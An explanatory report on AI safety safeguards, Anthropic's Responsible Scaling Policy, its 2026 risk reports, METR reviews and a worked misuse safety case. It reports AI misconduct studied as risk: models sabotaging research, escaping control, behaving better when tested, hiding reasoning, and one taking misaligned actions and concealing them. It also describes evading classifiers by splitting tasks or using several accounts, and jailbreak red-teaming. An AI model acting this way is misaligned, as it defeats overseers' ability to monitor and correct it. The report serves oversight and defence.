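# Risk management for general-purpose AI models: safety cases, model-level security and deployment safeguards

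## The protections around a general-purpose model and the harms they address

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many different products. A developer trains it once, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models, and the same model may then tutor schoolchildren, draft contracts, write software and answer questions about viruses. A dangerous ability in the model may therefore be present in all of those products. Risk management for such models means finding out how they could cause harm, estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reducing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, no technical safeguard works reliably in all contexts. Developers therefore use several safeguards on the same model.

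### Model, service and product

The model consists of its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and its architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use them. Anyone with a copy of the model can run and alter it. The hosted service is the computers and programs a developer uses to run the model for others. The product is what people open, such as a chatbot, a coding tool or the search box on a bank's website.

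Law and scholarship have been slow to distinguish AI models from AI systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) counted 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms and 43 of an AI model, and found many of them vague about the boundary. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, in the *AI Act Documents* collection, a model similarly needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

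Suppose a company sells a chemistry tutoring app that uses a model rented from a developer. When a student types a question, the app adds the company's own instructions and sends everything to the developer's service through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The service checks which account is calling and what that account may do. A classifier, a separate model that looks for content in a forbidden category, then checks the request. If it finds nothing, the service passes the text to the model, which generates an answer a few characters at a time. A classifier also checks the answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. The app may apply its own filter before the student sees anything, and slower programs may review the stored exchange later. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes most of these steps. Anthropic's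 *API Safeguards Tools* advises firms that build on Claude to store an identifier with every call and to consider giving each user one, so that they can trace a violation to a person.

What a protection covers depends on where it is placed. A filter in the tutoring app protects only that app. A classifier on the service covers every product that calls the service, but has no effect on a copy of the weights that someone runs elsewhere. Every copy of the weights retains what training put into them or kept out of them, though the holder of a copy can train it further.

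Sun and colleagues describe two cases in which the difference between a model and the application built on it mattered. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components of their application had led the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train the model, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, though the data may well have remained in the model's weights.

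### The harms

Developers aim their strongest protections at a short list of harms. METR, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the twelve policies cover help with biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or writing malware. Eight cover actions the model might take by itself, such as conducting AI research without people or escaping its developer's control. Eleven commit the company to guarding its model weights against theft.

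The main concern with biological and chemical weapons is sustained coaching, more than any single fact. Experts whom Anthropic consulted for its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described weapon-making as long, skilled and prone to failure, so a model would contribute mostly through repeated help over a long period. Anthropic therefore does not try to block every commonly available piece of information, such as the formula of a known nerve agent. Misuse for cyberattacks is harder to separate from legitimate use, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

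Theft of the weights matters because a thief gets the model without the service around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented case up to December 2025, but says that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A model can also act harmfully without a malicious user. This becomes a practical concern when the model works as an agent, running programs and using accounts on someone's behalf, and takes damaging steps that nobody asked for.

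The list omits many harms. These policies put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and nonconsensual sexual images, though both already happen. Companies address them mainly through ordinary usage rules.

### The layers

Developers can start protecting a model before they train it, by removing hazardous texts from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that searches every document for listed terms, then uses a small classifier to judge the documents that contain several of them. Fewer than one in ten documents needed the classifier. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology, and no worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted deliberate retraining on up to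 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what protections added after training could withstand.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, adds that the same texts are useful for vaccine research and that a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless ones. Removing knowledge after training ("unlearning") is weaker still. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that reversed it with fewer than 100 examples. Suppressing the knowledge during training may do better. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that an attacker needed over twenty times as much retraining text to restore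 it as after filtering alone. However, the model had one billion weights, and the figure may not hold for the largest models.

Most developers rely more on training the model to refuse harmful requests. They show it examples of good refusals, then reward answers preferred by human raters or by another model applying written principles. This stops people who simply ask for harmful help. But it changes the model's behavior without removing the underlying knowledge, so someone able to retrain the model can undo it with a few dozen harmful examples. Refusal training also fails against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries got past safeguards about half the time, based on developers' figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rate had been falling. Training a model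 to refuse more can also make it overcautious, so that it turns away ordinary medical questions.

Classifiers add a check that does not depend on the model's own behaviour. Anthropic built its classifiers by writing down which uses are prohibited, borderline and plainly fine, generating artificial conversations of each kind, and training language models to tell them apart. When a classifier flags a conversation, the service can block the answer or give the model extra instructions. Classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic describes as extracting detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a forbidden domain. Its classifiers have made such jailbreaks much harder to find, though paid testers still found a few. Classifiers also block some legitimate requests and require extra computation. A patient user can get round them by splitting a task into innocent-looking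 pieces or spreading it over several accounts.

Later monitoring is partly meant to catch that. Programs that don't have to respond within a second can be larger and more accurate, and can summarise many conversations to expose a pattern that no single one reveals. Anthropic uses what they find to retrain its classifiers within days or weeks, and to close accounts. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous half-year. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026. The company upheld 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals in the later period, or about one in nine. The ban totals include breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries, so they measure enforcement, not the number of weapons plots prevented. A ban also comes after the model has answered, so it can't take back what the user has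 already learned.

Vetted access lets a developer accommodate people who have good reasons to ask dangerous questions, for example by exempting a vaccine laboratory from certain classifiers or offering a powerful model to known organisations first. Anthropic checks that an applicant is a legitimate organisation with basic security and a clean record, continues to monitor it, and can switch the classifiers back on. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages also list identity checks and a separate verification programme for cybersecurity work. Vetting keeps out strangers but offers much less protection against a dishonest employee of an approved laboratory or an intruder using that laboratory's account.

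All the safeguards applied at the service depend on the weights staying there. On the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) lists controls that protect the weights, such as requiring several people to approve any access, planting decoy files that reveal intruders, and limiting how fast data can leave the network. The company aims these measures at criminals and other non-state attackers, and excludes sophisticated insiders from their scope. RAND's five-level security scale can be used to describe how strong an attacker such defences could withstand. Securing the weights does not prevent misuse through the service itself, and it does not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

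Developers use some of the same tools to guard against harmful actions by the model itself. They confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed computing environment with limited access to networks and files, and require a person to approve risky steps. They also monitor the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Confinement makes an agent less useful, and written reasoning does not always predict what a model will do.

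### The arithmetic of defence in depth

Engineers call this stacking of protections defence in depth. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, meaning that getting past one layer does not change the chance of getting past the next, then of 1,000 attacks, 100 pass the first layer, 10 of those pass the second and 1 passes the third, so 0.1% get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the same 100 attacks defeat every layer, 10% get through, and two of the three layers have added nothing.

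Safeguard layers usually miss some, but not all, of the same attacks. The share of attacks that gets through all three layers equals the first layer's miss rate, times the second's miss rate among attacks that beat the first, times the third's among attacks that beat both. If the first rate is 10% and the two later rates are 50%, the share is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%. That is twenty-five times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers failed independently, even though each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall.

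Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they coincide perfectly. They also compare seven methods of making models safe with seven conditions under which such methods might fail, and tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these conditions. They analyse training and design methods theoretically and do not measure classifiers or bans, but the question of whether failures coincide applies equally to those.

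A single event can disable several safeguards at once, as happened in 1961 when an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), one of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The break-up and the fall disabled three of them, and only the fourth, a switch, held.

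Some shared failures among an AI model's protections are easy to foresee. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves Claude models with special prompts or training, so wording that misleads the main model may also mislead the classifiers. Theft of the weights is the extreme case, because it removes classifiers, monitoring, bans and vetting at once. Controls outside the AI industry probably fail more independently. A firm that screens orders for synthetic DNA sees the same order whether or not the customer has jailbroken a chatbot.

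The calculation so far treats each attack separately, but one attacker may make many. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Account bans reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts. A universal jailbreak increases the risk, because a single success lets the attacker get answers to most of the forbidden questions.

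### Deciding how much protection is enough

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections once a model reaches it. Nine of the twelve companies in METR's comparison set such thresholds. Anthropic set one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. This threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which began in 2023 with a promise to pause and has relied on published risk reports since February 2026. Tests seldom show clearly that a model has reached a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help make biological weapons. Anthropic calls the safeguards and security controls it applied ASL-3.

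Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm, compared with the other tools available. Researchers can estimate it by giving one group the model and another group only the other tools, then comparing how far each gets with a harmless substitute task. The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Other companies ask what a new model adds to the models already on the market. Under that last comparison, each model in a long series can pass because it adds only a little danger, while the total danger keeps growing.

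Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the protections. A simple estimate multiplies the number of people likely to try to cause harm, the share who would get past the safeguards, the extra chance of success the model would give them, and the harm if they succeeded. Red-teaming, in which a developer pays or invites people to try to defeat its safeguards, provides evidence about the share who would get past them. Estimates of the number who would try depend on expert judgement, because nobody can observe it directly. There is no established procedure for checking, before release, a developer's decision that the residual risk is acceptable.

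A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Its author divides the main claim into smaller ones, supports each with test results and states the assumptions. The setting matters because an argument that relies on classifiers and account bans may be sound for a hosted service but worthless if the model's weights are public.

Outsiders can examine such an argument only to the extent that the developer publishes the evidence for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers vary widely in what they disclose about their safeguards, and that there is no standard outside audit of their policies. Anthropic publishes the most about its own safeguards and failures, including that it finished one round of evaluations three days late. As a result, more of the well-documented cases concern Anthropic than any other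 company. This difference in disclosure is not a reason to rank its protections above or below those of a company that publishes less.

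## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from a promise to pause to published risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks from its models. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk at an acceptable level. In February 2026 the company attached conditions to that promise. It now publishes regular reports on its models' risks and separately sets out what it thinks every leading developer should do.

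### The promise and its first revisions

The early versions of the policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to move it up to the next AI Safety Level, or ASL. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it could not yet specify protections for models several generations away. Anthropic later explained that it had also expected competitors to copy the policy and governments to act once a model visibly reached a dangerous threshold.

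Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or if six months of improvements had accumulated since then. Testers had to show that the model was well below each threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 on this basis in May 2025, without having established that any model needed it. Before release, the company also had to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse and attempts by non-state attackers to steal the weights. If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, the policy still allowed interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

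By then Anthropic had already revised the policy several times. In October 2024 it stopped fixing its tests in advance because, it said, the best tests changed too often. Instead, it asked its staff to make a reasoned case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, and dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety margin between a tested model and a dangerous one. In March 2025 it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Anthropic gave a reason for every change, and some of the reasons are good. The three-month cycle, for instance, had pushed its teams into frequent testing at the expense of better testing. But most of the changes replaced a rule that outsiders could check with the company's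 own judgement.

### The argument for dropping the unilateral promise

Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic judged that the old policy had worked in some respects. It had led the company to build better classifiers, the ASL-3 safeguards had proved affordable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But the policy had mostly failed to produce agreement about the risks. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials with human participants took so long that stronger models were available by the time the results came in. Because Anthropic was itself unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold, it had a weak case for asking governments to act.

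A single company may also be unable to build some of the protections that the old policy would have required at the higher levels. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that the top level of weight security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the remaining levels so that they were easy to meet, but said that this would have betrayed the purpose of the policy.

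The central argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that pausing is a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on all the leading developers together. If one developer paused to build better protections while the others carried on, the most capable models would come from the companies that did not stop, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and its influence over the rest of the industry. On this reasoning, a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do could make the world less safe even if the company kept it.

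This argument depends on a prediction about how rivals would respond. If a pause by one leading company prompted others to pause, or governments to intervene, it could have the opposite effect to the one Anthropic fears. The company concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" and says it is preparing for it. It therefore gave up the promise before any threshold had forced it to choose between stopping and falling behind.

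Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, listed the change among reasons to doubt Anthropic, in an exchange that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He objected that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the revision as necessary flexibility. He argued that a company raises the standard for the whole industry far more effectively from the frontier, and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its strict biological filters and a delay in releasing one of its models. These decisions are evidence of good faith, but they do not show what Anthropic would do if safety required it to give up its position at the frontier, the situation the original promise was meant for.

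In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that a company should honour a threshold even when it believes a particular crossing does not matter, because people rushing to release a product will always find reasons why it does not. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to rewrite a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it crosses none. The policy would then reflect Anthropic's intentions fairly well but would not reliably predict what it does in a given case. Mowshowitz accepts that a company must be able to relax its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to write strict ones, but wants a much higher bar for doing so while a release is pending.

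Part of the promise to pause remains in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are weaker. Neither commitment applies to a company in a close race with careless rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might consider pausing in other circumstances too.

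### The thresholds and the arguments they call for

A table in version 3.4 lists the thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each one regardless of what its rivals do, and what it recommends to the industry. Anthropic recommends that at each threshold a developer should make "a strong argument" that a certain kind of catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. The recommendations no longer list required controls.

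| Threshold | Ability or use that triggers it | What a strong argument must show |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the products or by stealing the weights |
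| New types of chemical or biological weapon | The model can replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | The same holds for well-funded and well-staffed groups |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and enough skill at acting alone and covertly that sabotage is plausible | The systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe |
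| Automated research | AI can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself | Neither state-backed users, nor malicious insiders up to the chief executive, nor the AI systems themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

For known types of weapon, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, and expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. The unilateral commitment therefore remains in force at the one level where the company already has the safeguards in place. At the automated research threshold, it promises projects such as ambitious security research and centralised records of its AI development, but says it cannot guarantee how safe AI that advanced would be.

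The evidence a developer needs changes as models become more capable. At first, the developer can simply argue that the model is not skilled enough to commit sabotage that does lasting damage unnoticed. Once that stops being true, the developer needs restrictions on what the model can access inside the company and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. At the automated research threshold, AI systems may have produced much of the evidence in the safety argument, so the developer has to consider whether the systems under assessment have manipulated that evidence.

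Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a strong argument. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are good enough. Until such bodies exist, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide for its own models.

The automated research threshold has been the hardest to define, and Anthropic rewrote it in April and again in July 2026. Either of two conditions meets it. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires that the company observes or expects twice the earlier rate of progress, that automation is a plausible main cause, and that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Twice the rate means two years' progress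 in one. For example, if three times the computing power and three times the efficiency make training nine times more effective in a normal year, a year at double the rate makes it 81 times more effective (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, which also depends on factors such as computing power.

In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall pace the same. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may simply continue. The decision fits that purpose, but it means that a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold.

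The table has no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 listed them as a capability to keep under review, and Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves them out of its core list of catastrophic threats.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Two kinds of publication now serve much of the purpose that the promise to pause once served. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic grades its own progress and has pledged to try not to lower a goal merely because it missed it.

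Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover the models in public use and the riskiest models used only internally, estimate the residual risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, it must compare itself with its competitors and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees outside the company's management. It must also acknowledge significant risk in absolute terms. These requirements partly address the worry about a long series of models that each add only a little danger, though the board and the trust may still approve every one.

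Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the company has redacted so much that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions. The trust may ask for a review at other times. Reviewers and their managers must not have a financial interest in the company, and reviewers may publish anything except confidential information.

### The August 2026 report as an argument

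In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models cause a catastrophe from "very low" in February to "low". Most coverage led with this change, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes its title from another disclosure in the report. The 186-page report describes the company's position as of 15 July and includes an unreleased model, Model 2, that Anthropic intends only for its own use.

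The part on misalignment comes close to a safety case. It covers eight forms of deliberate harm by a model, including weakening safety research, planting flaws in code, tampering with the training data of later models, and escaping the company's control. Honest mistakes and careless code do not count as misalignment. A model's processing counts as misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles.

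Anthropic divides misalignment into three types. The first is already known. The second is unknown, severe and pervasive, meaning it appears across a broad range of situations. The third is unknown and severe but confined to particular contexts, which testers might never have tried. The risk from each type is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would be expected to do and by the share of that harm the company's protections would fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum of these three risks.

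Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then supports verbal estimates of these quantities with eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning at length without writing it down.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment confined to particular contexts is low.
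5. The company's protections would probably stop known or context-dependent misalignment from causing a catastrophe.
6. They are "somewhat likely" to do so for pervasive misalignment.
7. The list of threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

The third claim has the most support. Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it used training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their conduct. The sixth claim is much weaker because, as Mowshowitz explains, Anthropic's protections depend on its understanding of its models, and that understanding is badly wrong if misalignment is pervasive and nobody has found it.

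The first claim supports many of the others. A model that cannot hide its reasoning or choose when to misbehave is easier to test, so the tests give better evidence that it is safe. Its misbehavior is also easier to catch. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, several others fail too. As with layered safeguards, these claims can fail together, because a single hidden ability would weaken both the evidence that misalignment is rare and the protections against it.

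Anthropic reasoned that the claims together would justify a rating of "very low". It chose "low" because it had become less certain of them, not because it had discovered that the models had become harmful. In an earlier assessment, Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" but said it was higher than before, because it had seen a model willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions of the model, to hide what it was doing.

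The report lists four ways the argument could be wrong. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. They may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and behave better during them. They may also have context-dependent misalignment that is more harmful and harder to find than expected. Three of the four concern things a model could conceal from its testers, so more testing of the same kind would do little to settle them.

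Mowshowitz agrees with the overall rating but rejects the claim that the list of threats is sufficient. Anthropic prepared for the eight threats it listed, so its success in dealing with them is poor evidence that it could deal with a ninth. Mowshowitz also doubts that the company would notice problems, because it took a long time to notice that models in one of its tests had open access to the internet. Anthropic discloses in the report that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had once left unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. These disclosures make the rest of the report more credible, but the lapses they describe weaken the claims that depend on the company following its own procedures.

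### METR's reviews

METR had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's next review, published on 20 October, covered the misalignment argument in the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any passage from it, but removed nothing. The reviewers made minor revisions in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz summarises the outcome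 as METR questioning the report's method but affirming that the risk was low.

A reviewer who sees only the company's written argument can find gaps in the reasoning, but cannot discover evidence that the company left out or overlooked. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its next project, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR published the results on 5 November, along with a review of the August report's section on automated research.

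Anthropic had concluded in August that it had not reached the automated research threshold. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a summary of the report on the forum LessWrong, notes that its models' abilities were growing at an accelerating rate but had not reached the required doubling. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable released model at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. These two judgments are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger becomes high.

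Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and how much its findings depended on them. It added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain what it meant.

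### The threshold and the pause in November 2026

In November Anthropic determined that it had met the automated research threshold, based on the progress it expected. The policy allows this because either an observed or an expected doubling of the rate of progress is enough. If only observed progress counted, the threshold would be met only after the acceleration was under way. However, a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

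Anthropic gave a different answer in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports its tests of that model. The definition may have contributed to the mismatch. One of its conditions concerns what the models can do in place of researchers, while the other concerns the overall pace of progress, which depends on many models and a lot of computing power. A company can therefore expect to cross the threshold without being able to identify the model responsible. The old if-then commitments would have worked badly in this case because they attached safeguards to particular models.

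A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable" under the policy, which makes it subject to the rule on compulsory outside review and to the surviving commitments to delay. Whether Anthropic must then delay depends on how it judges its lead and its rivals' protections, and Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to be sure.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The statement had more than a thousand signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

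On 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The pause is narrower than the one it promised in 2023, which also covered training. Holding back a release reduces the risk of misuse by customers. It does much less to reduce the risks of automated research, which arise mainly from models that a company uses internally. Model 2 was such a model, and Anthropic had never planned to release it.

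### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework keeps the if-then form that Anthropic has partly abandoned. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could open up new routes, and needs safeguards while still in development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate of progress, which would be reached sooner if both companies measured from the same starting point, but they use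 different ones.

OpenAI also made its commitments depend on its competitors, ten months before Anthropic did. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because only a rival's actual release can trigger it.

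The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Anthropic's thresholds do not cover manipulation. The framework recommends a level of security for model weights for each capability, and it addresses these recommendations to the whole field because one company's precautions achieve little if others do not take them. When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before public release. For the more advanced levels of AI research ability, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use, which a pause in public release would not affect.

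## A worked safety case for safeguards against misuse

The safety cases that Google DeepMind reviews before a release follow a method from older industries. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and it has since spread to aviation, railways and offshore energy. Companies in these fields had traditionally shown that a system was safe by following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not lead companies to examine the safety of a system as a whole. Under the safety case method, a system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

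*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives state what would count as safe enough. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. In the paper's invented example, the scope is a model with a trillion weights that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities such an event would require, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside red-teamers.

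In a safety case, a developer must explain why following its own policy keeps the risk acceptable, as well as show that it followed the policy. Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

### The developer's claims

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to use safety cases for advanced AI. A year later, Joshua Clymer and a different group, including researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, worked through a case for one kind of risk in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). They imagine a developer whose model could, without safeguards, give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. They leave open what the harm is and whether to measure it in deaths or money.

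The developer wants to show that the model, with its safeguards, does not add more than a certain amount of expected harm. Three claims support this conclusion:

1. The model could add that much harm only by helping novices along one particular route.
2. It will not do so as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

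In this safety case, a novice is a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks. Most of the safety case supports the second claim. The first claim implies that the model gives no significant help to skilled or well-funded groups, but the only support for it is the judgement of experts who have seen the results of capability tests.

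The developer uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

### Measuring the effort of evasion

Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the route to harm, and do not show them to the team that builds the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests. They may work in any order and use anything a novice could use, including other AI models and jailbreaks that are for sale. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests the model answered for a given amount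 of time spent.

Some safeguards, such as account bans, are hard to test this way. If the developer kept banning its red-teamers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be erratic. Instead, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account to their recorded time. A second red team measures how long this takes by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

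With daily retraining, a red-teamer who has a working jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next update. A real novice would gain less, because experts in the example judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

### From effort to expected harm

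The developer may know how long evasion takes but not whether that is long enough to discourage anyone. To work this out, it uses an uplift model, a set of equations that estimates how much harm the AI model adds. The table lists the inputs to these equations in simplified notation.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
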